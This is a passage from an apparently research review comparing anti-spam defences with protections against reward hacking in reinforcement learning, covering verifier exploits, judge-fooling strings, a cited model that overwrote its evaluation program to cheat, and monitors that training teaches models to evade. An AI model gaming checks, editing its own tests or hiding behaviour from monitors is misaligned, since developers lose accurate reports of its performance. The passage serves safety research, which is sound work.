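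If the starting model solves a problem 20 percent of the time and writes the trigger 0.1 percent of the time, only 1 in 201 accepted outputs will contain the trigger. If it solves the problem 0.01 percent of the time and still writes the trigger 0.1 percent of the time, 10 of every 11 accepted outputs will contain it. The trigger therefore makes up a smaller share of accepted outputs when the starting model is competent and a larger share when the problems are hard.

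This calculation treats each prompt separately. In a real model, habits learned on one prompt spread to others, which can change the ratio. The direction of the change depends partly on the trigger's conditional advantage.

### When wrong acceptances grow

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for the ratio to shift towards wrong answers. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer, and they treat training as continuous movement along the exact gradient of the acceptance rate. They divide outputs into correct answers (G), wrongly accepted answers (H) and rejected answers (N). For each group, s is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more probable, and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share grows exactly when

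(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term, called leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. For example, correct answers might look neater than rejected ones, and wrongly accepted answers neater still. Training that rewards neatness would then help the wrongly accepted answers most. If leakage is negative, it works against them.

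The other term, hack bias, is never negative and grows as q rises. Wrong acceptances can therefore contribute to more wrong acceptances.

Moya and colleagues ran a small simulation in which leakage was −1 at the start and |s_H − s_G|² was 4, so q would begin to grow only if it started above 0.25. When q started at 0.1, reward and correctness both improved. When it started at 0.3, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and when it started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout.

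Correctness can rise even while q is growing, because the policy may be getting more answers accepted overall. If p is the share of all answers that pass, correctness falls only when

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The rejected answers also affect how training turns out. Moya and colleagues kept the initial p and q the same and changed only the features of the rejected answers. In one version, correctness began to fall early in training, while in another it kept improving. Knowing the verifier's exact initial error rate wouldn't have let a developer predict which would happen.

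The researchers also tested a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The task was to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and wrong digits before them, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent copied hints and 40 percent answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

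If the starting model wrote correct answers and copied hints about equally often, as in its training mixture, the formula for the best policy would have kept the two roughly equal. In actual training, the model came to copy hints almost all the time, probably because copying is the same simple habit on every prompt. The researchers had deliberately taught the model to copy hints, so the result doesn't show how often a policy would discover copying on its own.

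### Stopping, inspecting and restarting training

A policy in training is easier to deal with than a spammer mainly because the developer controls the training. The developer can stop a run, repair the verifier and restart from a saved copy of the model that has never used the trigger. Spammers remember their old tricks and can return to them, as they did in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game. A restarted policy would have to find the trigger again, which it may well do if the developer hasn't repaired the verifier.

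A developer can also measure some costs that Dalvi et al. and Hardt et al. had to assume. The developer can sample the starting model to estimate how often it writes a suspected trigger, then do a trial training run to see whether the trigger becomes more common before anyone uses the model. An email provider can't run such a trial on actual spammers.

All of this requires the developer to notice that something is wrong. A provider learns about spam its filter missed when recipients complain, but nobody complains about a wrongly accepted training output, and the developer can't find the error from the verifier's own records.

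Moya and colleagues' remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers by checking whether they are really correct. Their method makes the wrong answers found this way less probable, but removes the part of the adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate, so probability shifts from wrong answers to correct ones. On the digit task, the policy reached 97.2 percent correct when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them.

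Auditing a quarter was probably enough because the wrong answers were so similar. Making one copied hint less likely would also have made others less likely. If the errors were more varied, the audits would have to find enough of each kind, and an expert might need hours to audit a single long proof or medical answer.

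## Which protections carry over to reward functions

Researchers have tested few protections against wrong acceptances while a policy was training against the flawed check. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found only seven that tested a defence in reinforcement learning against triggers the policy could learn to produce. Each covered one task or a few models. The survey omits some work, such as the style check for Gaia2's agent and Moya and colleagues' audits of accepted answers. The evidence is also narrow because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

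### Evidence that takes work to produce

The anti-spam measures that lasted longest targeted things that spammers could not easily replace, such as bank accounts. A developer can similarly reward only evidence that is hard to produce without doing the task, such as the answer to a hard mathematics problem, a working program, or a proof that a computer can check.

Running a program against tests shows only that it works on the cases they cover. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, in which an automated attacker got an incorrect repair past the tests on 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks. Adding correct tests would help, but when language models wrote tests to close such gaps, the new tests were defective 61.9 percent of the time and rejected even the reference repair.

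Tests are also poor evidence if the policy can change them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. After training, it cheated in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solved 1.2 percent of the problems. The researchers then identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that correlated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of outputs that showed it strongly. Cheating fell to 24.9 percent and the share of solved problems rose to 12.0 percent. Putting the evaluation program where the policy can't edit it would be a simpler protection.

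In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program checks every step of a proof, so persuasive writing earns no reward. But the program does not check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone translates a problem into Lean with contradictory assumptions, such as a whole number that is both less than 3 and greater than 5, any conclusion follows from them, and a worthless proof earns the full reward. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of Lean problems that reported 4,833 flaws of various kinds, including statements that nobody could prove.

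Proof checking did well in one training experiment on problems without an answer key. The most common answer in each group earned the reward only if a Lean proof supported it. One of the three policies averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when the reward was based on the correct answers. Translation into Lean was still a weak point, and only 84.5 percent of the answers that passed were correct.

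For some tasks, a program can test whether an answer still works after a change that should not matter. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this with puzzles about trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is the rule that trains with a red car go east. A policy can instead state that train 0 goes east, and a checker that tests only the resulting labels will accept this. Helff and colleagues therefore renamed the trains and cars and applied the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name now.

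Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each, with a maximum reward of 10. One copy was rewarded under the original names. Until about step 250, its answers scored about the same under both sets of names. Its training reward then kept rising while its score under the new names levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. The other copy was rewarded under the new names, and its gap stayed near zero. They did only one run of each kind, but the runs differed only in the checker.

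A ban on plain lists would have been easier to get around than the renaming test. GPT-5, for example, sometimes wrote what looked like a proper rule, in which a train goes east if it has one of several cars identified by name. The renaming test also catches this. It would still accept an answer that describes each eastbound train by all its colours and lengths, because renaming doesn't change those, so passing the test does not guarantee that the policy has found the general pattern.

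### Retraining a judge on outputs that fooled it

Lowd and Meek found that filters could cope with padded spam if operators retrained them often enough. A developer can similarly fine-tune a judge on fake answers. Zhao and colleagues repaired a judge this way, and it rejected nearly all of their fake answers, but they did not use it to train a policy.

Li and colleagues took this further step by fine-tuning Qwen3-30B on 10,000 examples, half to accept and half to reject. The examples to reject included strings from their search, some alone and some inside a plausible solution. They then did ten training runs on MATH with each version of the judge, and each run produced 8,000 outputs. The average number of wrong acceptances per run fell from 655 with the original judge to 42 with the retrained one. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few very bad runs had raised the original average.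 The share of correct outputs rose from 15.4 to 19.0 percent.

The judge also wrongly accepted far fewer empty outputs, down from 11,594 to 74 in the MATH and GSM8K runs combined, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of banned strings. Retraining did not solve every problem, since the policy still ended up averaging fewer than 30 words per answer in two of the ten MATH runs.

Li and colleagues also found new weaknesses by collecting 3,954 new strings from two other models. At least one of them fooled the retrained Qwen3-30B on 10.25 percent of the test prompts, compared with 0.42 percent in an earlier test with unfamiliar strings. The rates for other retrained judges ranged from 8.75 to 31 percent. Their other tests used the same harsh standard. When they instead searched the retrained Qwen3-30B's own outputs, none of the 807 candidates worked.

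The variety of the training strings mattered more than their number. In a test with unfamiliar strings, another judge, Omni-Judge, failed on 4 percent of prompts after training on ten strings of nine kinds, but on almost every prompt after training on 50 strings, most of which were of two kinds.

The main gap in this evidence is that Li and colleagues retrained the judge only once, before the policy's training began, and mostly used a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. They did not repeat the cycle to see whether a stronger policy would find new triggers. Lowd and Meek's experiment had the same gap. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) repeats the cycle for checks on AI agents. Its method repairs a check after an agent gets around it, confirms that honest work can still pass, and tries the repaired check on stronger agents. But the agents do not learn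 from the rewards, so this is closer to a series of audits than to training.

### Normalizing answers before scoring them

Email filters could undo many disguised spellings at once by converting text to a standard form. Before retraining the judge Qwen3-30B, Li and colleagues tried the same by removing special control markers and tidying the spaces in each response. The rate of wrong acceptances went from 96 to 97 percent. The judge also accepted ordinary text such as "Okay,", which tidying does not change. Most of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge contained unusual markers, so cleaning would probably help more with that judge.

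Rewording the whole answer is a stronger kind of normalization. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used it to test what a policy had learned from a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution instead of just the final answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 AIME problems, with scores from a Skywork process reward model as the only reward. On the 2025 problems, the model's average reward was 0.641, up from 0.246 before training. They then rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, and the average fell to 0.472. The wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent.

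The other 57 percent was not real progress either, because the model never solved more than about 4 percent of the problems during training. If Tiwari and colleagues had rephrased every solution before scoring it, the policy could still have earned more reward for elaborate but wrong mathematics. They used rephrasing only as a test after training, so nobody knows what a policy would learn if rephrasing were part of the reward.

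A policy trained with a process reward model from the Qwen family ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence earned the maximum reward because the reward model checks for the first wrong step, and the sentence has none. Paraphrasing the sentence would not have prevented this, because any paraphrase would also contain no errors.

### Requiring an answer to pass several checks

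A spammer who faced both word weights and fingerprints had to get past two checks with different weaknesses. A developer can require the same of a policy by rewarding only answers that pass two checks. This causes more wrong rejections. If one check rejects 10 percent of correct answers and the other independently rejects 5 percent, the pair rejects 14.5 percent. That may be worth it, since wrong rejections usually do less damage in training than wrong acceptances. (Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier does the opposite and accepts an answer that passes either check.)

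Two checks offer little extra protection if the same outputs fool both. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied this problem with reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five versions of a language model from different random starting points and fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary outputs. But they disagreed more about the outputs of a policy trained with one of them as its reward, which suggested that combining their scores would help.

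Combining five reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the models came from separate pretraining runs. Some reward hacking remained because all five models sometimes made the same mistake. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained to be helpful assistants overused certain answer formats.

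Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth about

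k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Even an unlimited number of equally similar judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli did not train a policy, but shared errors are a particular problem in a reward function because a policy that finds an output the judges all misjudge can keep producing it.

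Checks that work in different ways may share fewer errors. The style check in Gaia2 is one example, and Gupta and Joshi describe a clearer one. A small policy's score on GSM8K fell from 71 to 31 percent when a process reward model set the reward for each answer. The researchers avoided this by using an answer checker first and the process reward model only when every answer in a group had failed. A policy that could solve some of the problems then had less to gain from scoring well with the process reward model.

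### Secrecy and random variation

Email operators could make it harder for spammers to search for good words by hiding delivery results. A developer can keep a check's code secret, but the policy can still learn what passes from its rewards. Li and colleagues' policy, for example, learned from its rewards alone that empty outputs were enough to pass.

Secrecy works better when the hidden information differs from one prompt to the next, as with an answer key, where the reward on one problem reveals almost nothing about the answer to another. The renaming test for the train puzzles also needs to vary its new names. If the checker always changed "train 0" to "train A", the policy could in principle learn to write about train A. Choosing the names at random after the policy has answered would prevent this, because the policy could not predict them.

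Random variation in the check can also lower a trigger's average reward. A spammer could average out inconsistent verdicts by repeating each test. Training also averages over many outputs, but a lower average reward can be enough to keep a trigger from spreading. Suppose a developer picks one of two judges at random for each output. A trigger that works on only one judge gets 0.5 on average, while an answer that both judges mark as correct always gets 1.

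In the experiment with a planted keyword, a word that worked half of the time did not spread, but the models could already solve about a fifth of the problems. On problems that a policy almost never solves, an average reward of 0.5 is still much more than it would otherwise earn. A trigger that fools both judges also still earns the full reward, and Kohli's results suggest that such triggers may be common.

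Using a trusted checker on some steps also reduces the value of a trigger, though Egashira and colleagues' models usually kept writing it.

### Checks kept for measurement

A check can be good enough for measurement and still fail as a reward. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways of checking robots' behaviour. A check that ranks existing candidates mainly needs to be accurate on average, because the candidates did not come from a search for its errors. A check used as a reward, however, must have no weakness that training can find.

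A developer can train with one verifier and use another only to measure the results. If the first verifier's score rises much faster than the second's, the policy is probably exploiting the first verifier. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained two reward models on separate parts of a human preference dataset and used only one as the reward. Both scores improved, but a gap appeared between them as the policy drifted from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues think the experiment may have understated the problem, because both reward models had the same pretraining. In their own work, they measured results with a larger reward model and with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data.

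A judge kept out of training can still fail to detect the exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also got undeservedly high scores from the judge used for measurement. One of these policies won 89.6 percent of its comparisons on a creative-writing test.

A program can be more reliable than a judge at detecting when an agent uses a known loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) deliberately places loopholes in computer tasks and automatically records when an agent uses one. In earlier work with the same method, for example, the researchers hid a file containing the solution and recorded whether the agent read it. This method reliably detects the use of planted loopholes, but it does not detect the use of any that the designers overlooked.

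Training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. A developer who adds a check to the reward therefore risks losing it as an independent measure of the model's behaviour. Repeatedly adjusting the reward until the score on that check improves has a similar but weaker effect.

### Audits before training

An audit can remove simple faults from a reward function before a policy learns to exploit them. For example, a code checker might run only the tests the policy can see, or accept printed output as proof of success. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing, a standard method of testing software with many generated inputs, to reward programs. For Gaia2, Froger and colleagues tested their verifier on altered reference actions, including some changes that should affect the verdict and some that should not. Methods like these find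 only the kinds of fault that the test cases can reveal.

An audit can also use outputs from the policy itself. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from an untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests (about three tests per task) but failed a larger set of about 105. Training later generally rewarded more wrong programs on the tasks with higher counts (rank correlation 0.80). Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks removed about half of these wrong acceptances.

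The larger set of tests was sometimes wrong too. Zhang found that only about 48 percent of the programs that training had rewarded but the larger set rejected were definitely wrong. The audit also could not measure how much harm the errors would do, and in Zhang's runs they did almost none.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) argues for looking at the policy and the judge together, because training can reinforce a trigger only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. In that study, only 19 of the starting policy's 174,760 responses matched any of 14 known types of exploit, or about one in 9,200. Even that rate could be enough to start reward hacking, since the 128,000 outputs in one of the planted-keyword runs would include about 14 matches.

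A good result in an audit is weak evidence that a check will survive training. When Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings that would raise the Qwen process reward model's scores, the best ones they found lowered its average score on flawed solutions from 0.658 to 0.437. But a policy trained against the model reached the maximum reward within about 100 steps. Arunkumar and colleagues' audit also did not predict the size of the damage.

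### Protections without a clear counterpart

Blocklists, sender authentication and payment controls have no clear counterpart in reward functions. Every output comes from the same policy, so knowing the source does not help separate correct answers from wrong ones, and the policy has no account to lose. The drift penalty is the closest equivalent to a price, but it also applies to correct answers.

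### Comparison of the protections

| Property | Record against evaders | Evidence in training | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that takes work to produce | Closing bank accounts badly disrupted software sellers and made drug sellers change banks | Testing rules under new names kept the gap near zero, and proof checking nearly matched an answer key | Tests and formal statements can be incomplete or wrong |
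| Retraining | Restored filters when spammers kept using the same words | Average wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42 | Fresh searches found new strings, and nobody repeated the cycle with a stronger policy |
| Normalization | Undid known disguises but missed new ones | Rephrasing after training removed 43 percent of the reward gain, but nobody used it in the reward | Leaves wrong or empty content in place |
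| Several checks | Spammers had to get past word weights and fingerprints at once | Combining reward models reduced reward hacking, and a style check stopped one exploit | Judges share many errors |
| Secrecy | Hiding delivery results made searches harder | A policy found that empty outputs passed without being shown any strings | Rewards reveal what passes |
| Random variation | Spammers could average repeated tests | A keyword that worked half of the time did not spread | Probably weak on problems the policy rarely solves |
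| Separate check for measurement | User complaints revealed spam that filters had missed | Revealed gaps between training reward and quality | Can have the same errors as the reward |
| Audit before training | Tests on old mail did not predict how spammers would adapt | Predicted which programming tasks would reward wrong answers | Does not predict the damage |
| Sender identity and payment | Among the most durable measures, though spammers found ways around them | No clear counterpart | A policy has no accounts or money to lose |
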